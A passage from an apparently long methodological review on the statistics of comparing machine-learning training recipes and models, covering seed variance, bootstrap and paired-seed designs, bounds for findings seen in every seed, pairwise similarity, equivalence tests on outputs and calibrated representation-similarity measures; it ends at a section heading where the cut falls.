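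Knopov and Shvai simulated cases where seed-level variance dominated and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true difference between recipes only about 53% of the time. Training more runs narrowed the intervals without making them more accurate.

Sellam and colleagues proposed a two-level bootstrap that resamples both runs and items. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 seeds for each method and 60 occupations as test items. The p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both levels, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) estimates an effect of 0.0037. Averaging over five seeds and resampling the other data gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well gave an interval of −0.0031 to 0.0128, which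 includes zero, and the paper reports no effect.

The two-level bootstrap still gives intervals that are too narrow when there are very few runs. Resampling n values shrinks the estimated variance of their average by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is one-half for two runs. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with large seed-level variance, the 95% interval covered the true value 84% of the time with two runs and about 94% to 95% with five to eight. When the runs' scores on individual items were more strongly correlated, coverage with two runs fell to 73%. For two or three runs, they recommend the ordinary interval from Welch's t-test.

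### Pairing runs by seed

A team can train both recipes from the same seeds and analyze the difference within each pair. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, sets out what this gains. If both recipes have variance τ² and the correlation between scores from the same seed is ρ, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is

2τ²(1 − ρ) / n.

Pairing runs reduces the number needed when the correlation ρ between paired scores is positive, because anything that raises or lowers both scores cancels in their difference. At ρ = 0.5, the example that needed 12 runs per recipe would need 8 pairs.

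Sharma compared two government policies in a simulated economy, using 22 seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and pairing greatly narrowed the intervals. For one measure of inequality, the interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Sharma attributes the high correlations to seeds that led both versions of the economy toward similar tax policies.

Neural networks trained under different recipes may not share so much, even with the same seed. In Knopov and Shvai's two comparisons of image classifiers, the same-seed correlations were −0.23 and −0.44. With only ten pairs, neither is distinguishable from zero, but they give no reason to expect a benefit from pairing. At those values, a paired experiment would need 18 and 14 pairs respectively, compared with 14 and 10 runs per recipe without pairing. Sellam and colleagues considered a negative correlation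 unlikely enough to ignore. That is a reasonable prior guess, but if the correlation is negative, an unpaired analysis of matched runs understates the uncertainty.

Sharma's claim that pairing does no harm when the correlation is zero is true of the variance, but not quite true of a small experiment, because n pairs leave only n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 2n − 2. With five pairs, the correlation has to exceed about 0.24 before the paired interval is typically narrower than the unpaired one. Several pairs are still needed without the assumption of normal scores. As *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes, four pairs that all favor one side cannot reach significance in a two-sided sign test. A one-sided sign test, which TOST would need, cannot give a p-value below 1/16 with four pairs.

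Pairing is best justified when the two members of a pair share something substantial. Sellam and colleagues further trained each of their pretrained BERT models on data meant to reduce gender bias. The original models varied widely in bias, and the ranges before and after the extra training overlapped, but the paired analysis showed a clear reduction. A fine-tuned model and its parent also form a natural pair in a study of circuits. Runs of two architectures with different numbers of weights share little beyond a random seed, so treating them as independent is usually better. The team should choose between the paired and independent analyses before seeing the scores, since picking whichever gives the narrower interval would raise the false-positive rate.

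### When only two or three models exist

For large language models, the calculated number of runs is often unaffordable, but a study with fewer runs can still support some claims. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), for example, treats the training run as its unit of replication and, for most of its web-text designs, has two seeds at one billion parameters and three at seven billion.

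A comparison with only a few runs per recipe can rule out large differences. If the observed averages are identical, the 90% interval for the difference extends 2.9 between-seed standard deviations on each side of zero with two runs per recipe, 1.7 with three and 1.2 with five. Three runs can therefore support equivalence only for a margin well above the variation between seeds. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) likewise treats its three-seed comparisons as evidence against a large effect, but not as evidence that there is no effect.

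A reliable outside estimate of the noise narrows the interval. If the standard deviation is known from many earlier runs, two runs per recipe give an interval of 1.6 standard deviations on each side instead of 2.9. As with a Bayesian prior on the variance, the conclusion then depends on the new recipe being no noisier than the old one.

When there is only one model from a new recipe and many from an old one, Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting where the single model falls in the distribution of the others. The original BERT scored within the range of their 25 models on most tasks, above all of them on one task, and below all of them on another. Falling within the range is weak evidence that the recipes are equivalent. If scores were normal and the new recipe's average were one standard deviation lower, a single run would still land in the middle 95% of the old distribution about 83%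 of the time.

A team can also drop the claim about training recipes and ask only whether its particular models are equivalent. It can answer that question by testing more prompts instead of doing more training runs. This may be the question that matters for a widely used model that nobody will train again.

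## Yes-or-no findings and comparisons between pairs of models

The run counts for an equivalence test apply when every training run has a score. Many papers instead count the runs that show a finding, such as a circuit or head that "appeared in every seed". Others compute a similarity score for each pair of models, so a single run has no score of its own. The number of independent training runs limits what either kind of result can support, even when "all five seeds" or "45 comparisons" sounds conclusive.

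### Found in every seed

If a share θ of a recipe's possible runs contain the circuit, the probability that n independent runs all contain it is θⁿ. Five out of five runs would contain it 33% of the time if θ were 0.8 and 8% if θ were 0.6, so that result rules out neither value.

The exact one-sided 95% lower bound is the share at which a perfect record has a probability of exactly 5%:

θⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 0.05^(1/n).

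If a circuit appears in five of five runs, the lower bound on the share of runs that contain it is 0.55, because a 5% test would reject any smaller share. The circuit could therefore be missing from as many as 45% of runs. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for errors. If none of n trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 4.9% for 60 trials.

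If only k of the n runs contain the circuit, the bound is the share at which k or more successes have a probability of 5%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives it as the 5% quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. For a single failure, it solves

nθⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)θⁿ = 0.05.

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson method. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the method's lower limit is valid at every sample size, including three runs. The method is slightly cautious because counts are whole numbers, so the error rate can't be set to exactly 5% for every θ.

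A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior on θ gives a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) posterior. If there are no failures, the posterior's 5% quantile is 0.05^(1/(n+1)), the same as the exact bound with one more successful run.

| Runs | Exact bound, no failures | Bayesian bound, no failures | Exact bound, one failure | Bayesian bound, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
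| 10 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 29 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

To support the claim that at least 90% of runs contain the circuit, a team needs 29 successful runs and no failures. If one run fails, the team needs 46 runs in total. To support a claim of at least 99%, it needs 299 successful runs and no failures.

The posterior also gives a prediction for new runs. The number of successes among them follows a *beta-binomial* distribution, which accounts for both chance and uncertainty about θ. After five successes out of five, the next run has a 6/7 chance of containing the circuit, but the chance that five new runs all contain it is only 6/11. A second team that trained five seeds would therefore have a 45% chance of finding at least one without the circuit.

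Small counts can also exaggerate differences. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied when a very small transformer suddenly generalizes on arithmetic tasks after memorizing its training examples. In pilot runs, this happened in none of three seeds on one task and three of five on another. With ten seeds per task, the counts were three and four. The pilot runs did not rule out such similar rates, since the upper bound on the rate for none of three is 63%.

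### What the count counts

The bound depends on what counts as a success. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, searched nine training runs of the smallest Pythia model for attention heads that connect an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". In every run, the largest changes in this attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The shared timing is therefore a nine-of-nine result, with a lower bound of 0.72. A claim that the strongest head is in layer 3 would hold in only about half the runs, because it was in layer 4 in the rest.

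Yes-or-no findings depend just as much on the threshold. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) trained networks to add numbers modulo a prime, with ten runs for each of four settings at the prime 97. None of the 40 runs met the main criterion, but all 40 met a looser one that the researchers adopted afterwards. A team should fix its criterion before looking at the runs, as it would fix a margin.

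A "no" can also mean only that a result was not significant. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial language and compared their representations with brain scans of people learning it. The match was significant in all ten runs of models trained to predict the next token, four of ten trained to judge grammar, and none of ten trained with rewards. The last count puts an upper bound of 26% on how often such a run passes this test, but it doesn't show that the reward-trained models don't resemble the brain data at all.

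Another problem is that "seed" does not always mean a training run. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits in GPT-2 small, the seed selects the prompts. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) keeps components found in at least four of five circuits, but the five seeds vary the search within one trained protein model. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.282 in GPT-2 small, with a 95% interval from 0.2817 to 0.2827 based on 20 seeds. Those seeds set the starting weights of a probe that reads the model's activations, and the paper notes that the interval leaves out variation between datasets, checkpoints and model families. Agreement across such seeds shows that an analysis is stable, but it covers only one training run. When one of one runs shows a result, the exact lower confidence bound on the proportion of runs that would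 show it is 0.05.

The runs or other trials must also be independent. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports exact bounds for counts, such as a lower bound of 91% for 33 of 33. Because two responses came from each prompt template, it also reports results that count each template once.

Finally, the bound is valid only if the team chose the circuit before counting. Suppose a team checks 100 candidate components, each of which appears independently in half of all runs. About three of them will appear in all five runs by chance. Dividing the 5% error rate by 100 corrects for the search and lowers the bound for a component found in all five runs from 0.55 to 0.22. It is better to search in some runs and count in others. The same applies to learned features that reappear in every run.

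### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

Similarity between models is a property of pairs. Ten runs give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, but each pair shares a run with 16 of the other 44. If one run is unusual, all nine of its pairs are unusual.

Suppose nine of ten runs have a similarity of 0.80 to each other, and the tenth has a similarity of 0.50 to all of them. The average over the 45 pairs is 0.74. The standard deviation of the pair scores is 0.121, so treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.121 / √45, or 0.018. The correct calculation accounts for a single run having produced all nine low scores, and gives 0.060, more than three times as much.

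Whether the team treats pairs or runs as independent can reverse its conclusion. If it treats pairs as independent, the one-sided 95% lower bound on average similarity is 0.71, which supports a claim that the average is above 0.70. If it treats runs as independent, the bound is 0.63, which doesn't support the claim.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, give the general formula. They write the score for models i and j as

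x_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij,

where a_i is model i's tendency to score high or low with every partner, and e_ij is specific to the pair. If these terms have variances σ_a² and σ_e², the variance of the average over all pairs of M models is

4σ_a² / M + σ_e² / [M(M − 1)/2].

Only the pair-specific part of the variance shrinks with the number of pairs. Going from 10 runs to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190 but only halves the part due to individual models, which is often large. Across 38 language models and 703 pairs, Tieman and Markou attributed 58.6% of the rank variance in their distance measure to individual models.

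The problem is familiar in political science, where a change of leadership in one country can affect its relations with every other. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) showed in simulations that standard errors are far too small when they ignore that pairs share members. The paper's correction was reliable with about 50 to 100 units, but most studies of mechanisms have fewer training runs than that.

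### Resampling and leaving out whole models

For smaller collections, one remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole models instead of pairs. Tieman and Markou draw 38 models with replacement, form every pair among them, and recalculate the result. If the same model is drawn twice, they leave out its comparison with itself, which would otherwise count as a perfect match. In 300 simulations with no true association, their 95% intervals excluded zero 3% of the time.

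*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether one resamples pairs or models. The study mapped directions found in one model into another and measured how much of the effect of the second model's own direction they recovered. It included 11 models, which give 110 ordered pairs. For directions that pick out correct answers to science questions, the simplest map recovered an average of 16% of the effect. Resampling pairs gave an interval of 2% to 30%, which excludes zero, but resampling models gave −23% to 46%, which includes it.

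The other remedy is the *jackknife*, which leaves out one model at a time. If x̄₍ᵢ₎ is the average without model i, and x̄ is the mean of these averages, the squared standard error is

[(M − 1) / M] × Σ (x̄₍ᵢ₎ − x̄)².

In the example, leaving out the unusual run gives an average of 0.80 and leaving out any other gives 0.733, so the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.004), or 0.060. The formula is needed because any two of the ten averages share most of their data, which makes their ordinary standard deviation, 0.021, too small. Tieman and Markou found that jackknife and bootstrap intervals agreed closely. With three runs, neither method is dependable. One bootstrap sample in nine contains the same run three times and has no usable pairs.

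Yang and colleagues computed leave-one-model-out intervals for their ten seeds per training objective. For each run, they mapped where in the brain the model's representations matched the scans, then correlated the maps across all 45 pairs of runs within each objective. In the first layer, the average correlation was 0.868 for the next-token models (interval 0.793 to 0.943) and 0.113 for the grammar models (0.003 to 0.224). Yet the grammar models' internal representations were about as consistent between seeds as those of the next-token models, so similar representations did not guarantee similar brain maps.

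To support a claim that two recipes share a mechanism, a team can test whether runs from different recipes are nearly as similar as runs of the same recipe. Ten runs of each recipe give 45 pairs within each recipe and 100 between them. The team calculates the average similarity for each of these three sets of pairs, then resamples whole runs and recalculates the averages each time. It checks that the between-recipe average is less than δ below each within-recipe average. The team should also require high similarity within each recipe, since the between-recipe average can easily match a low within-recipe average.

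### Permutation tests with few runs

A permutation test checks whether the recipe labels matter by reassigning them to the runs in every possible way and counting how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. With three runs per recipe, there are 20 possible assignments, so the one-sided p-value can't be below 1/20. There are 70 assignments with four runs per recipe and 252 with five.

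The limit is stricter for many similarity scores. If the statistic is the average similarity within recipes minus the average between them, swapping the two recipe labels leaves the statistic unchanged. Each value therefore occurs at least twice across the possible labelings. With three runs per recipe, the smallest p-value is 1/10, so the test cannot be significant at the 5% level.

The team has to permute model labels rather than pair labels. Six models give 15 pairs, six within a recipe and nine between recipes. Shuffling the pair scores would allow 5,005 arrangements and p-values as low as 0.0002, but most of those arrangements match no labeling of the six models.

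If the runs are matched by seed, the test swaps labels within each pair, so ten pairs allow 1,024 arrangements. Yang and colleagues used a seed-matched test of this kind and found that next-token models resembled each other more than they resembled grammar models (p = 0.001). This is about the lowest p-value possible when all 1,024 arrangements are counted.

With three runs per recipe, a test may be unable to reach significance whatever the data. Evidence of sameness therefore has to come from the interval for the difference between within-recipe and between-recipe similarity.

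### Seeds cannot stand for model families

More seeds reduce uncertainty about one recipe but provide no information about other architectures or datasets, because every run uses the same ones. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, two-layer networks met the main criterion in nine of ten runs when the prime was 31, but in none when it was 23 or 47.

Findings can also depend on model size. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads developed very similarly across seeds of the same size, but larger models developed them earlier and to a greater degree. Rivière and Trott found that some heads in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model still attended to the clarifying word when its position or part of speech changed. No head in the 14-million-parameter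 model handled both changes, and testing nine seeds of that model alone could not have revealed this difference.

For a claim about model families, the sampling unit is the family, meaning models that share an architecture, data and training code. If scores vary between families with variance σ_f² and between seeds with variance σ_s², the average over F families with n seeds each has variance

σ_f² / F + σ_s² / (Fn).

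Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between model families and 0.02 between seeds within a family. Fifty seeds from one family give an apparent standard error of 0.003, but the true standard error for a claim about families in general is 0.10. Using one seed from each of five families reduces it to 0.046, and using ten seeds from each reduces it only slightly further, to 0.045. A few seeds per family still help to check whether the finding is reliable within that family.

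The same holds for counts. If a circuit appears in all ten seeds of each of five families, treating the 50 runs as independent gives a lower bound of 0.94 on the share of runs in which it appears. The lower bound on the share of families in which it always appears is 0.55, because it is based on only five families.

Resampling models does not solve this problem when several come from the same family. The 11 models that Armstrong and colleagues compared include three each from Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so a claim about families would have a sample size of five. Family seems to matter little for at least one of their results, because with a better map, directions that control refusal recovered 102% of the effect both within and across families.

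A result of five out of five families supports the bound of 0.55 only if the families are a random sample from a defined population. Trott points out that nobody has established what a representative sample of language models would be. Researchers use the models that developers release, and these often share training data and design choices. A team can make its sample more informative by choosing families that differ in the properties most likely to affect the mechanism. It can also name those families in its claim.

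## Evidence from outputs

The easiest way to argue that two models work alike is to show that they behave alike, since anyone who can run both models can collect the evidence. Researchers compare accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, and loss, which measures how little probability a model gave to the text that actually came next, averaged over many positions. They also measure item-by-item agreement, the share of inputs on which two models respond the same way. The most demanding comparison covers the whole output distribution, meaning the probability of every possible response to each input. Models with identical output distributions also match on the other measures, but models can match on accuracy or loss and still respond differently to many inputs.

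### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The table shows three ways their errors could overlap.

| Errors | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Same outcome | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same questions | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% | 0 |
| Never on the same question | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

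The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from independent errors, here 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If B copied A's outcome on a random share c of the questions and answered the rest independently with the same accuracy, κ would equal c.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) warns that kappa still depends on accuracy. Kappa is undefined when both models are perfect, and its maximum falls when their accuracies differ. For models with accuracies of 80% and 60%, it cannot exceed 0.55.

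An equivalence test on accuracy cannot distinguish the three rows. With 10,000 questions and no shared errors, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy extends about one percentage point on each side of zero. TOST with a margin of two points would therefore support equal accuracy, even though the models differ on 40% of the questions. Equal accuracy guarantees close agreement only when both models are very accurate. For example, two models that are both 99% accurate can differ on at most 2% of questions.

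A compressed model often disagrees with the original on individual answers even when their accuracy is similar. Compression saves memory by storing the weights with fewer bits or deleting some of them. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term *flips* for answers that change after compression. Accuracy usually changed by 2% or less, but flips sometimes exceeded 5% and reached 13.6%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 evaluations and found 145 in which the compressed model's accuracy exactly matched the original's. In half of these, more than 7% of items had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The most extreme case was a 198-question test on which 34 answers became wrong and 34 others became right, together about a third of the test. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on such a short test.

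Item-level agreement can also hide differences in accuracy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of deleting weights from a small Google model, tested on school mathematics problems. The two methods moved the output distribution equally far from the original model's and changed nearly the same share of the model's choices, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

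### An equivalence test on loss

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* used TOST to compare the loss of mixture-of-experts language models with five different router designs. Such a model contains many small subnetworks and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The models had about 80 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia text. For each of the ten pairs of designs, the study computed the difference in loss on 50 batches of validation text, then resampled the batches to get an interval for the difference. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. A margin of 0.03 is about one point of perplexity (the exponential of the loss) here, since all five designs had a perplexity near 34.

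These intervals come from resampling only batches, so they describe one run of each design. The same procedure gave a significant difference of 0.013 between two seeds of a single design, called Wide.

The paper also lists final perplexities for three seeds of each design, so the test can be repeated with the run as the unit. Wide scored 33.93, 34.35 and 34.37, and a design called Deep scored 34.62, 34.67 and 34.67. Converted to loss, the average difference is 0.013, with a 90% interval from 0.004 to 0.022. Welch's version, which allows for Wide's much larger variance, gives 0.001 to 0.025. Both intervals fit inside 0.03. The same calculation supports equivalence for all ten pairs at 0.03 and for six at 0.02. The paper's conclusion at 0.03 therefore still holds with the run as the unit, although three runs per design are too few to reveal rare failures.

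The margin has a weaker basis. The paper justifies 0.03 by comparing it with the 0.013 gap between Wide's two seeds and with the 0.033 advantage of a standard linear router, which it treats as a design known to differ. Both are sensible reference points, but the first comes from one pair of runs and the second from a single run of the linear router. The 90% interval for the router's advantage runs from 0.025 to 0.041, so even this design may not differ from Wide by more than the margin. Among the five designs, the widest interval ends at 0.030, the margin itself. Because these values are so close to the margin, the result depends heavily on whether the researchers fixed it in advance. Neither reference point explains why a difference in loss smaller than 0.03 would not matter to someone using the models.

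Equivalence in loss also did not extend to question answering. The study compared three of the designs on three benchmarks with an equivalence margin of two percentage points, and only one of the nine comparisons passed. The models scored near chance, so these benchmarks had little ability to detect real differences, and we can learn little about the designs from the failures.

### An equivalence test on probes

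*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* used the model as the unit of replication, which is more suitable for a general claim. Its probes read a model's activations to find tokens that the model predicts worse than its confidence suggests. To test whether a small neural network does this better than a linear probe, the study averaged the difference between the two probes over seeds for each of ten models, then applied TOST to the ten averages. The probes were equivalent at a margin of 0.03 on a correlation scale.

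The margin is 0.03, twice the largest change in score among a model's three best layers (0.015). The choice among those layers is almost arbitrary, so the study treats a difference comparable to its effect as too small to matter. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why the margin is doubled. The study treats scores up to 0.15 as little or no signal and scores of at least 0.21 as healthy, so the margin is half the distance between those categories.

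The result also depends on the training settings. The neural-network probe beat the linear probe by more than 0.03 in six of the seven models with a clear signal when the study tuned it separately for each model. Across the ten models listed for that comparison, the average gain is about 0.038, with a 90% interval from 0.028 to 0.048. This interval does not support equivalence. Half of the ten are Qwen models, so the interval is probably too narrow for a claim about models in general.

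### How far behavior varies with the seed

Repeated pretraining runs show how much agreement to expect from models that share a recipe. In *PolyPythias*, accuracy was generally consistent across the ten seeds at each size, but kappa for the individual answers settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions with 25% agreement by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer about 63% of the time. *PolyPythias* compared every run with seed 0, so the comparisons at each size are not independent.

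Agreement had been higher early in training. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had only begun to give non-random answers. The researchers suggest that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer, so high agreement can come from a shared lack of skill.

Two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy, and their training loss also spiked. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters. A team that picked three of those ten at random would miss both outliers 47% of the time.

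Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared whole next-token distributions for five of the ten seeds at each size. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s) / q(s)],

where p and q are two runs' probabilities for the next token s. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. They averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text and found four phases:

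- Until about step 16, every run gives nearly equal probability to all tokens.
- By step 256, the runs have learned how common each token is and have become much more alike.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they begin to use context and move sharply apart.
- After that they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

The smallest models were about as far apart at the end of training as at the start. Loss fell throughout training, so during the third phase the runs got better at prediction while becoming less alike. Comparing average loss would not have revealed this divergence.

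Agreement between models also depends on the test text. The runs agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. A test set dominated by common words would therefore overstate how similar two models are.

Fehlauer and colleagues also explain why a correlation between two models' predictions can mislead. Two untrained models have almost the same distribution, but their correlation is near zero because the small differences within each distribution are random. If two models predict from word frequencies alone and one is much more confident than the other, their distributions differ but their correlation is near one. KL divergence avoids both problems, but it requires models that divide text into the same tokens.

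These results give a baseline for comparing recipes. If runs of one recipe agree with a kappa of only 0.5, then a kappa of 0.5 between two recipes is no evidence that the recipes differ and weak evidence that they behave alike.

### Tests of the whole output distribution

Many people use language models through an API, an online service that returns responses without exposing the model. The provider may have compressed or altered the model without telling them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) developed a test for such changes. The null hypothesis is that the API and a trusted copy of the model have the same output distribution.

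The test uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two responses have the same token. With A and A′ as independent responses from one model and B and B′ from the other,

MMD = E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2E[k(A, B)].

If two responses from the same model match at 10 positions on average and two responses from different models match at 8, the MMD is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4. The test rejects the null when the MMD is larger than random sampling would usually produce.

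The test's median power was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt. Power was much lower against a version that stored the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models. Some deviations were large. One provider's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

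The other 20 endpoints passed, but that does not show that they served the original model. The researchers accepted either of two numerical precisions as genuine and used a strict 1% threshold, both of which reduce the test's power. They flagged an endpoint only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected the null, so an alteration that the test detects 30% of the time would usually pass. With the character-by-character comparison used in the audit, the test missed a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 a quarter of the time, even at the looser 5% threshold.

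This version of MMD can also be zero for two models with different output distributions, however much data is collected. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Two responses match at one position on average, whether they come from the same model or different ones, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but chose the measure because those without it can have low power in small samples.

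*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test that takes one response per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy. The test then ranks the tokens in the API's response using the copy's probabilities. If the two models match, the rank statistics should be uniformly distributed. The null hypothesis is again that the distributions are identical, so a passing result has the same limitation.

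*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) applies an equivalence test to whole distributions. The null hypothesis is that a distance between them, such as MMD, is at least a margin θ. One version of the test uses a normal approximation and can produce too many false claims of equivalence when the margin or the sample is small. A bootstrap version controls the error rate better but has less power.

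Liu and Gandy also propose setting θ to the smallest value that gives the test a chosen power. This helps in planning a study but is a poor way to justify a margin, because a smaller sample would give a wider margin.

### What equal behavior supports

Close agreement on a random sample of prompts supports replacing one model with the other on prompts of that kind. If two models give the same answer on all of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the 95% upper bound on their rate of disagreement is 0.1%. For someone choosing between two APIs, that bound may be enough. It does not cover other kinds of prompt, such as sentences that name John first when every tested sentence named Mary first.

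More varied prompts can expose some differences in mechanism, but formal results show that others cannot be detected from input-output data. In the mixture-of-experts study, models with similar loss differed in their internal processing. Deep sends each token through its experts three times, and the first two updates point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.805. In a variant with a separate routing step for each pass, the similarity fell to 0.049, but the loss was equivalent to Deep's at the 0.03 margin. The paper presents this as evidence that different routing can give equally good models, and does not claim that the designs share a mechanism.

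Disagreement in outputs is also limited evidence against a shared mechanism. Two models that give different answers to the same input must differ somewhere in their computations, but a small numerical change can reverse a close decision while leaving most of the computation the same. The Pythia runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, yet Trott found that their previous-token heads developed in very similar ways across seeds.

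## Evidence from internal representations

Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, so many researchers compare the models' activations as well. A model's *representation* of an input at a given layer is the list of that layer's activations. Researchers run both models on the same n inputs and store the representations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each activation. The number of columns is the layer's *width*.

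Similarity measures compare relations among the inputs, such as which inputs each model represents as alike. Comparing activations neuron by neuron would not work, because the models may differ in width and two training runs of the same recipe can encode the same information in different neurons.

### Two measures of similarity

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, is one of the most common measures. After subtracting each column's average, it is

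CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. One can also list the inner products between every pair of inputs in an n-by-n table for each model, and CKA is the cosine similarity between those two tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

CKA stays the same if someone shifts, rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales either representation. It changes under other linear transformations, even reversible ones. Suppose one model's representation has 100 uncorrelated directions with equal variance, and a second model's is identical except that one direction is stretched tenfold. The two representations contain the same information, but their CKA is only 0.20.

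A high score on centered kernel alignment (CKA) can also be misleading. Suppose each model's representation has 100 directions. The models share one direction, which has 100 times the variance of each of the others, and the other 99 are unrelated between the models. In a large sample, CKA is about 0.99. A circuit that reads one of the small directions could be missing from the second model with almost no effect on the score.

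*Mutual k-nearest neighbors*, or mKNN, uses only the identity of each input's closest neighbors. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the k inputs nearest to input i in the two representations, then

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The score on this measure does not change as long as the neighbor lists stay the same, even if distances change a great deal or whole groups of inputs move relative to each other.

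### Why unrelated representations score above zero

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two features of ordinary practice that inflate similarity scores.

One is width. In a finite sample, a column of X and an unrelated column of Y almost always have some small covariance by chance. CKA squares these covariances and adds them up. If the columns are independent with variance 1, the sum averages

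d_X × d_Y / (n − 1),

where d_X and d_Y are the widths. After CKA's normalization, the baseline grows with the ratio of width to sample size. For normally distributed data of equal width d, it is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations score about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and about 0.8 at a width of 4,096.

Width also inflates scores when the models are related. Gröger and colleagues construct representations whose true CKA is ρ² and prove that, for a fixed sample size, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width increases, however small ρ² is. The chance baseline for mKNN is k / (n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs.

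Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, and the highest score arising by chance tends to rise with the number of comparisons. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores would increase with size even if their representations had nothing in common.

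### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems with a permutation test:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and take the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's tables, using the same shuffle for all its layers, so that each input is now matched with a random other input.
3. Recompute every layer pair and again take the highest score. Repeat with new shuffles, typically 200 to 500 times.
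4. Pool T with the shuffled scores, sort them, and find the threshold c that about 5% of them exceed. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 scores.
5. Report max[(T − c) / (1 − c), 0].

Calibration rescales the raw score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.50, for example, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20. If the two models' representations are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time. The shuffled scores used to set the threshold have the same widths, sample size and number of layers as the real score, so the threshold already accounts for the inflation these cause. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the correction then doesn't account for picking the highest score.

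The guarantee requires the inputs to be interchangeable. If a team writes ten prompts from each of 100 templates, its shuffle has to account for which prompts share a template.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

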